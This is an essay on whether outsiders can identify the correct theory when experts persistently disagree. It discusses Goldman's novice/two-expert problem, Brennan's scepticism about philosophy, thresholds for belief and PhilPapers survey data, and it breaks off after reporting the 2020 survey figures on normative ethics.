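# Can Non-Experts Identify the Correct Theory When Experts Persistently Disagree?

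## The problem an outsider faces when experts disagree

People depend on experts for most of what they believe about medicine, the climate, history or the economy, because nobody has the time or training to check it all. This becomes a problem when the experts contradict one another. Social epistemologists, philosophers who study how people find out what is true with the help of others, ask what someone should believe when she cannot settle a question herself and the people who seem able to settle it give incompatible answers.

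German television viewers faced this problem on 27 January 2019, when two professors, the chest specialist Dieter Köhler and the epidemiologist Heinz-Erich Wichmann, debated on the talk show *Anne Will* whether nitrogen oxides, which diesel cars emit, were harming people in German cities. Germans had been discussing whether to ban diesel cars from city streets to meet the EU limit of 40 micrograms per cubic metre. The German Society for Pneumology had argued, from an analysis of 400 papers, that the gases harm elderly and ill people even below that limit. Köhler had written a reply, signed by 113 others, most of them doctors. He said that the studies confused correlation with causation, and that if small breaches of the limit were toxic, smokers, who inhale a million times the concentration, would be dead within months. According to Grundmann, in *Experts*, Köhler was quick on air and had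 common sense on his side, while Wichmann argued awkwardly and cited one study after another. The press reported the next day that the audience was baffled.

Suppose a viewer had no opinion about nitrogen oxides before she started watching. She understands the point about smokers, but whether it is a good point depends on toxicology and statistics that she has never learnt, and the two people who have learnt them disagree.

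In this case, she could have learned a good deal about the difference between the two men from a quick search on Wikipedia. The overwhelming majority of scientists who study the matter sided with Wichmann, and Köhler, who ran a hospital, had never done research on nitrogen oxides. Her problem would be much harder if she looked both professors up and found that each was a respected researcher on exactly this question, and that their colleagues were just as divided.

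### The novice and the two experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave the outsider's predicament its usual name, the novice/two-expert problem. The novice either has no opinions in the field or does not trust her own enough to use them, and time, cost or ability will keep her from becoming an expert before she has to decide. The problem is whether she can have good reason to trust one expert more than the other while remaining an outsider.

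This worry goes back to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who only pretends to be one. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson's reliance on an expert is bound to be blind. Goldman thought this too bleak, though he called his own conclusion "decidedly mixed".

A general rule of trust does not help the viewer choose between Köhler and Wichmann, as Goldman points out. The philosophers Tyler Burge and Richard Foley both hold that a person may accept what others tell her unless she has some reason not to. This rule permits the viewer to believe either man, but she cannot believe both. To choose between them, she has to learn something about the two men or about what other people think.

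Experts can judge one another more easily than an outsider can judge them. Goldman calls their task the expert/expert problem, and he takes his account of it from the philosopher of science Philip Kitcher. A toxicologist deciding how far to trust a colleague can compare his claims with what she herself believes about toxicology. If she can't judge him directly, she can ask other toxicologists whose judgement she has already checked against her own. Either way, she starts from her own knowledge of the field. An outsider lacks that knowledge, so she learns almost nothing about an expert from finding that he shares her hunch about exhaust fumes.

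Goldman compares the outsider to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. The juror does not know who committed the crime, but he can find out whether each witness was at the scene and learn the result of an eye test without forming a view about the crime itself. The outsider is looking for similar evidence about the reliability of experts such as historians or epidemiologists.

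### Experts, peers and deference

In Goldman's account, an expert holds many more true beliefs about a field than the great majority of people do, and has the skill to apply them to new questions. Goldman also requires a minimum level of knowledge, which he admits is vague, because if nearly everyone is badly mistaken about a field, avoiding one or two common errors does not make someone an expert. Expertise in this sense is different from a reputation for expertise, which a charlatan can have and an unrecognised genius lacks.

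Grundmann objects that a person can acquire many true beliefs about a subject without becoming an expert in it. He imagines Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but has a world-famous mathematician for a friend and can get the answer to any question from him at once. Max acquires many true mathematical beliefs this way, but nobody would call him a mathematician. Grundmann therefore defines experts by the evidence they possess and their skill in reasoning from it, provided that these make them competent enough. The objection matters to an outsider because a field may contain people like Max, whose opinions are correct or incorrect exactly when somebody else's are.

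In *Deference to Experts*, Worsnip describes the problem that the gap between real and reputed expertise creates for an outsider. The outsider can see who has the status of an expert, such as a professorship, a title or invitations to appear on television, but that status does not guarantee that a person is usually right. If she counts only people who are usually right as experts, then experts certainly deserve her trust, but she can no longer tell who they are, because she could check their answers only if she already knew the right ones. Worsnip tentatively suggests that the outsider might treat people with the status as experts unless she has strong reasons to think them unreliable.

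Goldman separates the main questions of a field from questions about the state of the debate, such as what evidence exists and how leading researchers have responded to it. Two people may know the debate equally well while one is largely wrong about the main questions. By Goldman's strict standard that person is not an expert, though Goldman allows a weaker sense of the word that covers both. An expert who is wrong about one disputed question but right about most others meets even the strict standard. So when experts disagree, they may be very knowledgeable people who differ on one hard point, or many of them may be largely wrong about the main questions. These two situations can look much alike to an outsider.

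An outsider would have some reason to favour one of two experts if that expert had plainly seen more of the evidence or was plainly less biased. The difficult cases are those in which she can find no such difference, and philosophers call the experts in them epistemic peers. Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, defines two people as peers on a question if they are equally familiar with the relevant evidence and arguments, and equal in general intellectual virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. He concedes that no two people would qualify on a strict enough reading, and compares this with height, where whether two people count as equal depends on how finely one measures. Some philosophers use the word more loosely, for people who are equally likely to be right, whatever their separate strengths and weaknesses. On either usage, peers need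 not be reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) notes that two fools can be peers, so an outsider who learns that two experts are peers still does not know how often either of them is right.

Most philosophical writing on peers is about whether each disputant should lose confidence on discovering that an equal disagrees. An outsider has no opinion to give up. She is deciding whether to defer, which means adopting a view because an expert holds it and not because she has judged the reasons for it. Michael Huemer, Linda Zagzebski and Grundmann hold that when a person lacks expertise on a matter and can identify experts, she should put her own judgement aside completely and believe what they tell her. Jennifer Lackey replies that this would oblige her to believe an expert who said something obviously absurd. Neither position settles whom she should defer to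 when the experts are split.

An outsider can also believe a theory to some degree without fully accepting or rejecting it. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1; someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that it is raining has a credence of 0.9 in rain. An outsider might give one theory a credence of 0.6 and its rival 0.4, then change these figures as she learns more about the people who defend them.

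### Splits that close and splits that last

In *Why Disagreement-Based Skepticism Cannot Escape the Challenge of Self-Defeat*, Grundmann describes a very close presidential election. Two equally renowned forecasters poll different but equally representative samples of voters, and after the vote they announce different winners. An outsider has no reason to prefer either forecast, but the count will soon settle the matter. Many scientific disputes are also settled, though more slowly, as results accumulate and opinions converge.

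Other disputes are persistent disagreements, which continue even though each side has long had access to the other's evidence and reasons. For example, historians disagree about how far a wish to intimidate the Soviet Union moved Harry Truman to drop the atomic bomb on Japan in 1945. Philosophers disagree about whether people could have free will in a world where earlier events fix everything they do. Kelly remarks that the philosophers who say yes do not imagine they have a secret argument that would convert their opponents. Grundmann describes an extreme form of persistent disagreement, which he calls systematic disagreement, where the camps are also roughly equal in size and no belief in the field is free of controversy.

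How long a dispute has lasted is not enough to show which kind it is. A dispute may last for decades only because nobody has managed to carry out the decisive test, and it may end within a year once somebody does. In a persistent dispute, sharing more of the existing evidence would not help, because the experts disagree about what that evidence supports. An outsider cannot make that sort of judgement for herself.

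Long disagreement among experts can also lead people to suspect that a question has no correct answer. Some philosophers have drawn that conclusion about ethics and other subjects. Disagreement alone does not establish it, and for some questions it is hard to believe. Kelly insists, for example, that there is a fact about what Truman's motives were, however much historians disagree about them. The outsider's problem arises only for questions that have a correct answer.

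### What it would mean to identify the correct theory reliably

An outsider might use some procedure to choose among the competing theories, but people who call such a procedure reliable may have quite different standards in mind.

The least demanding standard for a procedure for choosing among rival theories is that it should do better than chance. If there are *k* theories and exactly one is true, a random guess finds it with probability 1/*k*, so the procedure's probability of finding it, *p*, must be greater than 1/*k*. A stricter standard is that the procedure should be right more often than not, so that *p* is greater than 1/2. Brennan (2010), in *Scepticism About Philosophy*, applies this stricter standard when he argues that an outsider who cares equally about finding the truth and avoiding error has no good reason to take up philosophy. The two standards are the same when there are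 only two theories, but with three or more, a procedure can be much better than guessing and still usually be wrong.

In an example adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Janice and Danny are about equally good at mathematics and often get different answers to the same homework problem. When they differ, Janice is right 40% of the time, Danny is right 40% of the time, and both are wrong the remaining 20%. A classmate who cannot do the problems at all copies Janice's answer whenever the two differ. If each problem has five possible answers, guessing would be right 20% of the time, so the classmate does twice as well by copying Janice. But she is still wrong on three out of five disputed problems. She would do no better by copying Danny or by tossing a coin to decide which of them to copy.

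She could instead decline to pick an answer and give a credence of 0.4 to Janice's, 0.4 to Danny's and 0.2 to the possibility that both are wrong. Over a long run of disputed problems these figures would match the results, so she would meet a different standard, calibration, though she would have no answer to hand in. A person is well calibrated when the claims to which she gives a credence of 0.7 turn out true 70% of the time, and likewise for every other figure.

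Calibration is easy to mistake for accuracy. In an example from the forum LessWrong, someone who chooses between two options, is right 60% of the time and is always 60% confident is perfectly calibrated. Someone who is right 90% of the time but 99% confident is less well calibrated but knows much more. An outsider can even be perfectly calibrated with no knowledge of the subject. If every dispute is among four theories, exactly one of which is true, she can give each theory a credence of 0.25. A quarter of the theories will be true, which matches her credence, but she won't have identified the true one in any dispute.

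Janice and Danny could work out their percentages because somebody eventually told them the right answers. Nobody can do that in a persistent disagreement. The outsider therefore has to use other questions, or what she can learn about the experts, to estimate how well a procedure meets whichever standard she adopts.

### The procedures open to her

The outsider can follow one expert, or join that expert's school and accept all its doctrines. She can count the experts on each side. She can try to judge how credible they are, and Goldman lists five sources of evidence for this, including their arguments and the interests they have at stake. She can check their past predictions against what happened. Or she can decline to choose, and either withhold belief or divide it among the rival theories.

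## The argument that philosophy is too unreliable to trust

In *Scepticism About Philosophy*, Brennan argues that someone who studies philosophy until she is convinced by a theory of what consciousness is, or of what makes an action right, will probably end up with a false belief. He thinks that philosophical questions have true answers and that someone may already have found them. Kant, he says, may have got everything right. But equally careful philosophers have arrived at hundreds of incompatible doctrines, so a newcomer who uses their methods has little reason to expect to reach the truth.

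### The agnostic and the ten doctrines

Brennan imagines an agnostic who has no opinion on most philosophical questions and cares equally about finding the truth and avoiding error. She will give up her agnosticism only for a method that is more likely than not to give her true beliefs. In *Philosophy, Famine Relief, and the Sceptical Challenge from Disagreement*, Seipel calls this the reliability requirement.

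Another premise of the argument is that philosophers disagree widely even though they are epistemic peers. Surveys find clear majorities among philosophers on a few well-known questions, but Seipel accepts that they remain divided on most of the basic ones, such as what knowledge, justice and causation are.

To show how this disagreement bears on the agnostic's own prospects, Brennan imagines ten competing doctrines in the philosophy of mind, one of which is true. A tenth of the members of the American Philosophical Association accept each doctrine, and everyone who studies the subject ends up accepting one of the ten. Before she begins, the agnostic can foresee that she will accept some doctrine and think it more likely to be true than its rivals, because every philosopher thinks this about his own. She has no reason to expect better luck than other philosophers have had, so she should put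 her chance of reaching the true doctrine at about 1 in 10.

Brennan assumes here that the agnostic will either accept a doctrine at random or accept it with a probability equal to the share of her peers who hold it. He admits that he has no good account of how people actually form philosophical beliefs and is using randomness in its place. He also allows that someone with an IQ many times the average philosopher's, who lived long enough to read every philosophy book ever written, could reasonably expect to do better than others have, though no real agnostic is like that.

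Brennan grants that philosophers may be twice as likely as other people to have true answers to philosophical questions. But if studying philosophy raises a person's chance of having a true answer from 5% to 10%, that is still far below the reliability she wanted.

Brennan compares her to a traveller who wants to go to São Paulo. Thousands of such travellers board planes at random at Dallas-Fort Worth, filling every seat on every departing flight, and nobody tells them where they are going. Only a few hundred land in São Paulo. The travellers at least find out on landing whether they have reached the right city. Philosophers are worse off, because those who have reached the truth have no visibly better grounds for thinking they are right than their mistaken peers do.

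Brennan concludes that people who have not taken a side should stay agnostic, a position he calls outsider scepticism. An outsider sceptic can accept that many philosophers are justified in what they believe. Insider scepticism is the more drastic view that even the best philosophers lack good reasons for their beliefs and should give them up.

### Trusting one philosopher instead

Brennan's argument is about taking up philosophy, which means reading texts, debating, drawing distinctions and making new arguments. But most people who want an answer from a field ask an expert instead of joining the field themselves. Suppose the agnostic skips the study and adopts the doctrine of a philosopher of mind. If she picks one at random from the philosophers in Brennan's example, her chance of adopting the true doctrine is again 1 in 10, so she should decline to defer for the same reason that she should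 decline to study.

This version of the argument needs fewer assumptions than Brennan's own. He has to guess how years of study would change the agnostic's mind, whereas the odds of a random draw follow from how many philosophers hold each doctrine. But the agnostic does not have to choose at random. She could do better if she could tell which philosophers are more likely to be right, and only the assumption that they are all peers rules this out.

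In *Doubts about philosophy?*, Grundmann compares a layperson faced with expert disagreement to someone who wants to know the temperature outside and finds two thermometers with different readings. If she knows only that the thermometers are usually equally reliable, she cannot decide which reading to believe. A philosopher who already finds one theory more plausible does not face this choice, although the disagreement may give him a reason to doubt his view. This difference helps explain how outsider scepticism could be correct even if insider scepticism is mistaken.

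### Why the agnostic needs a chance above 50%

Brennan says that the agnostic needs a better than even chance of a true belief, but he does not derive that threshold. It depends on how much she values truth and how much she minds error. William James wrote in 1897 that people who want knowledge have two commandments, to seek truth and to avoid error. Dorst observes in *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy* that a person could obey the first by believing everything and the second by believing nothing. The agnostic therefore has to decide how much each aim matters to her.

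Suppose that a true belief is worth 1 to her, that a false belief costs her *w*, and that suspending judgement is worth 0. If a theory has probability *p* of being true, the expected value of believing it is

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × *w* = *p*(1 + *w*) − *w*.

She should believe the theory only if this is greater than 0, the value of suspending judgement, which means only if

*p* > *w*/(1 + *w*).

Brennan's agnostic cares equally about truth and error, so for her *w* is 1 and the threshold is 1/2. In the example of the ten doctrines, believing any one of them has an expected value of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so she does better to believe none. The threshold rises as error becomes more costly:

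| Cost of a false belief (*w*) | Probability needed for belief | Theory with a 10% chance | Theory with a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | above 9% | believe | believe |
| 0.5 | above 33% | suspend | believe |
| 1 | above 50% | suspend | believe |
| 2 | above 67% | suspend | suspend |

She would have reason to believe one of the ten doctrines only if she valued a truth more than nine times as much as she minded an error. As Brennan says, someone who did not mind error at all should pick a doctrine at random, since it might be true. In a field as divided as the one in his example, his advice therefore suits almost anyone who dislikes being wrong.

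In a less divided field, the advice depends much more on the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) works through a case where the evidence supports a credence of 0.65 in a claim. Someone who reads that evidence correctly should believe the claim if she thinks a false belief is one and a half times as bad as a true belief is good, because her threshold for belief is then 0.6. If she thinks it is twice as bad, her threshold is about 0.67 and she should suspend judgement.

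The same calculation raises a difficulty for the advice to stay agnostic. If each of the ten doctrines has a 10% chance of being true, each has a 90% chance of being false. That is well above the agnostic's threshold for belief, so she should believe of each doctrine that it is false. If one of the ten is true, nine of these beliefs will be right and one wrong, for a total of 8, against 0 for suspending judgement. She should suspend judgement about all ten only if she thinks a false belief is at least nine times as bad as a true one is good.

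In *Na-Na, Na-Na, Boo-Boo, the Accuracy of Your Philosophical Beliefs Is Doo-Doo*, Walker (2022) recommends this policy of disbelief for many disputes among three or more rival views, and argues that people who follow it would have a higher ratio of true to false beliefs than the average philosopher. But if one of the ten doctrines is true, one of the agnostic's ten denials must be false. The policy also leaves her original question, what consciousness is, unanswered.

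Some philosophers deny that believing a theory requires thinking it highly probable. In *How Low Can You Go?*, Jackson argues that philosophers should believe their favourite theories while having only a middling to low credence in them. If Jackson is right, a philosopher may reasonably believe a theory while giving it a credence of 0.3. But the agnostic would be no more likely to be right if she picked a theory, and someone who minds error as much as she does would still expect to lose by believing one.

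### Refuted theories and future agreement

Defenders of philosophy often point out that it trains people to think critically, and that physics, economics and other sciences grew out of it. Brennan agrees, but he thinks these benefits don't show whether philosophy is good at supplying true answers to philosophical questions, which is what the agnostic needs to know. Similarly, a hammer that cured tooth decay but was bad at driving nails would be a good thing to own, but it wouldn't be a good hammer.

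A more relevant defence is that philosophers make progress by showing which theories are false. In 1963, for example, Edmund Gettier described people whose justified beliefs were true only by luck, and so undermined the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. Brennan answers that ruling out a wrong theory does not supply the right one, especially if the number of possible theories is infinite. If the number is finite, each refutation raises the agnostic's chance of accepting the true theory, but with ten equally likely theories, philosophers would have to refute eight to bring her chance up to 50%.

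Refuted theories also tend to come back in better forms, as W. D. Ross's moral theory has done. In 1925 Wilbur Urban, a former president of the American Philosophical Association, listed philosophy's recent achievements to show that it makes progress, including that nobody was moving back towards Kant. Brennan notes that eighty years later Kantian views had many defenders. Brennan adds that a person who hopes to find the truth by elimination has a reason to examine and attack theories, but no reason yet to accept one.

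Philosophers might agree once they find better methods, as natural scientists did after they took up experiments and mathematics, but Brennan replies that philosophers have made this promise before. Hobbes thought that people would agree if they started from clear definitions, Hume tried to introduce empirical methods, and Kant claimed to have found the mistaken assumption behind the quarrel between rationalists and empiricists. None of them brought agreement. Brennan also thinks that the best philosophers tend to diverge in their views, since defending a new doctrine well is part of what makes a philosopher great.

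A contributor to Syndicate's *Metaphilosophical Skepticism and its Discontents*, a 2024 symposium on a book by the philosopher János Tőzsér, objects that inferring future failure from past failure assumes philosophers will keep using the same tools, and that Tőzsér does not show they must. Descartes had a method nobody had tried, so it was reasonable for him to hope it would work. This is a fair defense of people trying to invent new methods. But the agnostic has only the present methods, and the possibility that better ones will appear is, if anything, a reason for her to wait.

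### Justified beliefs that are probably false

Philosophers also dispute whether peers with the same evidence can rationally hold opposite views. Nicholas Rescher argues that they can. In his account, philosophers judge theories by qualities such as plausibility, generality and elegance, and can reasonably weigh these differently. Someone who cares most about plausibility will accept different theories from someone who cares most about building a system. Brennan grants for the sake of argument that such disagreements can be rational. A philosopher might then be justified in believing that he is right and his peers wrong, while accepting that they are justified in their views too.

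This may be a good reason for philosophers to keep their views, but Brennan denies that it gives the agnostic a reason to adopt one. Even if studying philosophy were certain to give her a justified belief, that belief would probably be false, and she wants the truth. She has no interest in Rescher's qualities unless theories that have them are usually true. Such theories seem not to be usually true, since philosophers who look for those qualities end up with incompatible theories. She would be no better off if rational disagreement were impossible, because philosophers would then have to give up their own disputed beliefs.

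Brennan's answer separates justification from truth more sharply than some philosophers would. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces many more true beliefs than false ones. On their view, a process sure to give the agnostic justified beliefs would usually give her true ones, which would satisfy her. But nobody could honestly promise her such a process. When ten camps of equal size contradict one another, at least nine philosophers in ten are wrong. If they all use the same process, it is unreliable, and by the reliabilist's standard none of them is justified.

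### Arguing from different starting points

Seipel accepts that philosophers disagree widely and that an outsider is unlikely to do better than they have. He attacks the reliability requirement because he thinks it expects too much of any method. People can settle a dispute by argument only if they already share enough beliefs to argue from.

Seipel's main example is a debate that Peter Singer began in 1972 with an article on famine. Nearly everyone agrees that a person should save a child from drowning in a shallow pond, even if it means ruining their clothes. Singer drew from this the principle that people ought to prevent very bad things whenever they can without sacrificing anything morally significant, and concluded that most people should give far more to famine victims than they do. Critics rejected the principle as too demanding. Singer's supporters kept it and said that ordinary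 intuitions about spending on luxuries were mistaken. The critics tend to start from strong views about property and personal freedom, while the supporters tend to start from impartiality and equality. Seipel doubts that any method of argument will bring the two sides to agree unless they find a conviction that both hold more firmly than the views that divide them.

People agree more easily when they share more beliefs. Seipel suggests that one would expect medieval Catholics to agree about what the rich owe the poor, because they all believed that God meant material goods for everyone. Scientists also depend on shared beliefs. They cannot defend continental drift to someone who has no true beliefs about geology, glaciers or fossils, but this does not make their methods bad. Seipel concludes that disagreement among philosophers may show only that they started from very different beliefs.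 A sceptic who blames their methods should first show that they have enough in common to resolve the particular question at issue.

This is a good defence of philosophers, but it does little to help the agnostic. If nine philosophers in ten are wrong about consciousness because they began with false assumptions, she is as likely to be wrong in trusting one of them as if they had reasoned badly. Seipel comes close to conceding this. He allows that an outsider might want to stay away from philosophy while philosophers start from such different points, and he objects mainly to the conclusion that they will never converge.

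Chappell (2018), in *Philosophical Expertise, Deference, and Intransigence*, goes further and argues that even the most skilled philosophers reach the truth only if they start from roughly the right place. There are many internally coherent worldviews, he says, and philosophers argue mainly by removing contradictions and drawing attention to possibilities others have overlooked. A skilled philosopher who starts in the wrong place may end up with a more coherent set of false beliefs. This is why Chappell does not defer to David Lewis, whom he considers a better philosopher than himself, on the theory that every possible world is a real, concrete universe.

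Chappell would defer to another philosopher only if her verdict were evidence of what he would conclude after ideal reflection, which requires her to share his starting points. He also warns that it would be "epistemically shady" to pick experts who already agree with you and claim to be deferring to them. His rule avoids this problem only if a person chooses philosophers for their assumptions and is then prepared to accept unexpected conclusions.

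Brennan's agnostic cannot use this rule because she has no philosophical convictions to compare with anyone's. Chappell, responding to a reader's challenge, makes a similar point about physicists' disagreement over how to interpret quantum mechanics. He thinks outsiders might suspend judgement because they have no idea which side they would take after ideal reflection, while a physicist could reasonably hold a view. Brennan distinguishes between outsiders and insiders in philosophy in the same way.

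However, most people have more convictions than the agnostic. Paár (2015), in *Disagreement, Self-Refutation and the Minority Report of the Meta-Skeptics*, points out that many people who have no philosophical theory still find some philosophical claims more plausible than others, and would need philosophical methods to make their beliefs consistent with each other. Chappell's rule could help such a person choose a philosopher to follow, but it cannot establish that the claims she found plausible were true.

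Chappell also thinks that Brennan assesses the reliability of the wrong thing. Chappell describes a philosopher's method as reflection from his own starting points, and holds that disagreement with people who start elsewhere is no evidence that this method is unreliable. Grundmann gives an example of how a reliable method could exist in a deeply divided field. Two philosophers disagree about six questions. On each question, one uses method A and the other uses method B, and each philosopher uses each method three times. Method A always gives the right answer and method B always gives the wrong one. The philosophers are equally reliable, since each is right about half of the questions, even though method A is perfectly reliable.

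An outsider who knew this could answer all six questions correctly. But she can't learn it from the philosophers' answers, which show her only that they disagree every time.

Defining methods too narrowly is also a danger. Paár describes a method that partly involves reading one theory's supporters less critically than its opponents. People who used it would seldom disagree, but only because it leads to the same conclusion whether or not that conclusion is true.

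Chappell's final defence is that people have nothing better to rely on than their own starting points. In *Philosophical Pluralism and Modest Dogmatism* (2021), he argues that philosophers can't prove their assumptions right from a neutral standpoint, so they can at best hope to be lucky, but working towards a coherent view at least gives them a chance of being right. One reader replied that if reaching the truth is a matter of luck, and nobody can tell who has reached it, scepticism seems to be the right attitude. Chappell answered that people should revise a judgement only if they have some reason to think another is better, and that the mere existence of rival views doesn't give them one.

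This principle protects judgements a person has already made. The agnostic has made none, and she can go on suspending judgement instead of trusting her luck. By her scoring, that is worth 0, compared with −0.8 for joining one of the ten schools at random. Chappell's advice would suit someone who minded error much less than she does.

She could also study philosophy without accepting any doctrine. Brennan's example excludes this, because he supposes that everyone who studies the philosophy of mind ends up accepting one of the ten doctrines. But a student could adjust her credences as she read, and finish with a credence of 0.3 in one doctrine and almost none in another, without believing either. The unreliability argument counts against accepting a doctrine, so it does not rule out this kind of study. Still, if equally able people read the same arguments and their credences shift in different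 directions, she should not expect her own to move much closer to the truth.

### Whether philosophers are experts

Licon (2012), in *Sceptical Thoughts on Philosophical Expertise*, uses the same disagreement to argue that philosophers are not experts on the questions they dispute. Like Goldman, he separates knowledge of a debate from knowledge of the answers. He grants that philosophers have the first kind, which he calls second-order expertise. It includes knowing exactly what Hobbes thought about freedom, whereas first-order expertise would make them reliable judges of whether people have free will.

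Licon argues that experts must be reliable, and that reliable people should usually agree, because most of the time they will be giving the same true answer. If nineteen out of twenty calculators give the same answer to every problem, it is much more likely that the odd one is broken than that the other nineteen have all broken in exactly the same way. Philosophers are like calculators that keep giving different answers. A temporary dispute would not show a lack of expertise, since biologists may disagree for a while when one theory is replacing another. But philosophers have been disagreeing since Plato, so Licon concludes that they lack first-order expertise.

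This is a good argument about philosophers as a group. If two people each answered 90% of the same yes-or-no questions correctly, they would agree on at least 80% of them, so a group that is always evenly divided cannot consist of highly reliable people, though it might contain a few. Grundmann compares philosophers to a basketball team that makes half its shots, where one player may never miss and another may never score. Licon calls it highly implausible that a minority of philosophers are reliable, but he does not explain why. He would have a reason if all philosophers were peers, because peers should be about equally good at finding the truth.

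Other philosophers have suggested why training might fail to produce first-order expertise. Bach presents their argument in *In Defence of Armchair Expertise*, which defends philosophers against it. Stockbrokers, clinical psychiatrists and long-term political forecasters generally do no better than novices, and researchers attribute this to too little feedback during training. According to the argument, philosophers also get no direct feedback on their theories, so outsiders should give those theories no more credence than a novice's.

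If Licon is right, an outsider can still learn a lot from philosophers. She can ask one of them which theories people have proposed, what the main arguments are and whether a particular argument is any good. But she should not accept a theory just because he says it is true.

### Whether the argument refutes itself

Brennan used philosophical methods to reach his conclusion, so if those methods are unreliable, he seems to have no right to trust that conclusion. Brennan replies that philosophy may be reliable on the few issues a sceptic needs, such as probability and the notion of an epistemic peer, but unreliable on the rest. He adds that it would be embarrassing if this objection were philosophy's best defence.

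Paár finds the reply inadequate, because anyone could claim that their own theory belongs to the small part of philosophy that works. He also thinks that Brennan relies on more philosophy than he lists. For instance, Brennan needs a view about what philosophy's methods are, and he needs to assume that it aims at truth, though he says that philosophers disagree about its aims.

Paár then gives a version of the objection that does not depend on what counts as philosophy. If people should suspend judgement on every question about which peers disagree, they should also suspend judgement on that principle, because peers disagree about it. Bryan Frances, who defends a similar scepticism, accepts that he should suspend judgement about the principle but still uses it as a rule of thumb. Paár replies that other philosophers reject it even as a rule of thumb. Licon tries to avoid the problem by appealing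 to beliefs he expects his readers to hold already, without claiming to know that philosophers lack first-order expertise.

The objection is strongest against the claim that everyone has a duty to suspend judgement on disputed questions. Brennan's agnostic does not need such a strong claim, because she has no philosophical beliefs to give up and can remain agnostic until someone gives her a good enough reason to adopt one. Paár himself concedes that a more moderate sceptic, who says only that people lack positive reasons for their philosophical beliefs, does not seem to undermine her own position.

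The agnostic also doesn't need most of the philosophical assumptions that Paár finds in the argument. Her 50% threshold follows from what she wants, and she can want truth from philosophy even if others deny that philosophy aims at truth. If ten camps of equal size contradict one another, at most one philosopher in ten is right, whichever theory of justification is correct. It is harder to infer her own chance of being right from that figure, because she may not be in the position of someone who picks a philosopher at random.

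## When an outsider's chance equals the share of experts who hold the true view

Brennan argues that because a tenth of philosophers hold the true theory of consciousness, an agnostic has about a 1 in 10 chance of reaching it. Seipel calls this step from the group to the individual the bridge premise, and he thinks it is hard to reject if philosophers really are peers. It rests on the proportionality assumption, that an outsider's chance of ending up with a theory equals the share of peers who hold it. People can easily confuse this assumption with arithmetic about how often the group is right, which is beyond dispute, or with advice about how strongly to believe each theory. Both the assumption and the advice need further support.

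### The ceiling on a divided field's accuracy

Suppose every expert in a field accepts exactly one of three incompatible theories. Half of them accept theory A, 30% accept B and 20% accept C. If B is true, 30% of the experts are right. A field's average accuracy on a question is the share of its members who accept the true theory. It therefore can't exceed the share who accept the most popular theory, which is 50% in this example. This limit applies no matter how able the experts are, and an outsider can calculate it without knowing which theory is true.

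On many philosophical questions, no answer has the support of a large majority of experts, which limits an outsider's chance of picking the true one. *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers 2013) reports the 2009 PhilPapers survey of philosophers at 99 leading departments. According to Chalmers's *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, the leading answer had less than 60% support on 23 of the 30 questions, and 50% or less on 16 of them. If the true answer to one of those 16 was among the options, at most half of the philosophers chose it.

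Greater disagreement among peers does not necessarily lower the agnostic's chance of reaching the truth, though Brennan also claims that it does. If 90% of experts in a field accept a false theory and 10% accept the true one, and 40% of the experts then switch to the true theory, the field goes from near consensus to an even split, but its accuracy rises from 10% to 50%. Dellsén, Lawler and Norton, in *Would Disagreement Undermine Progress?*, also argue that a discipline can make progress while disagreement within it grows. Greater disagreement lowers the highest accuracy a field could have, but its actual accuracy may be very different.

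### Picking an expert or picking a theory

An outsider who copies an expert picked at random meets the proportionality assumption exactly. Her chance of ending up with the truth also depends on how probable each theory is. Let *s*ᵢ be the share of experts who hold theory *i*, and let *p*ᵢ be the probability, given everything she knows, that theory *i* is true. She lands on theory *i* with probability *s*ᵢ. Since a random pick gives her no information about which theory is true, the probability that she lands on theory *i* and that it is true is *p*ᵢ × *s*ᵢ. Adding this up over all the theories gives her chance of being right:

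Σ *p*ᵢ*s*ᵢ.

If each theory is exactly as probable as it is popular, *p*ᵢ equals *s*ᵢ and the sum becomes Σ *s*ᵢ². For shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, that is

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38.

She would do better to adopt theory A, the most probable theory, which would give her a 50% chance (max *p*ᵢ) of being right. Following a random expert does worse because half the time he sends her to a theory that she already considers less likely. Choosing the most probable theory can never give her a lower chance than following a random expert, because the chance from following one, Σ *p*ᵢ*s*ᵢ, is a weighted average of the probabilities and cannot exceed the largest of them.

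This difference doesn't appear in Brennan's example. His ten doctrines have equal support, so if they are also equally probable, the agnostic has a 10% chance of being right whether she copies a random philosopher, picks a doctrine at random or joins one of the largest schools. If three theories instead had the support of 50%, 30% and 20% of experts, and probabilities to match, a theory picked at random would be right 33% of the time, a random expert 38% and the most popular theory 50%.

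Popular theories may also be more or less probable than their shares suggest. The shares in this table stay at 50%, 30% and 20% throughout:

| Probabilities of A, B and C | Random expert | Most popular theory | Most probable theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 38% | 50% | 50% |
| 80%, 15%, 5% | 45.5% | 80% | 80% |
| 33% each | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 20%, 30%, 50% | 29% | 20% | 50% |

Copying a random expert gives at most a 50% chance of picking the true theory, however likely each theory is to be true, because no theory is held by more than half of the experts and the theories' probabilities add up to at most 1. So Brennan is right that someone who wants a better than even chance should not copy a random expert when no theory has a majority.

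The ceiling does not apply to an outsider who chooses a theory for herself. If A is 80% probable, she has an 80% chance of being right if she adopts it, even though only half of the experts accept it. To rule this out, Brennan would have to show that no theory is more than 50% probable, and that cannot be shown from the shares of experts alone.

### Normative ethics in the PhilPapers survey

Real experts divide less neatly than the supporters of A, B and C. In 2020 PhilPapers asked philosophers to choose between three families of moral theory. Roughly, deontologists judge acts by duties and rules, consequentialists by their results, and virtue ethicists start from good character. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 32% of the 1,741 who answered accepted or leaned towards deontology, 31% consequentialism and 37% virtue ethics.

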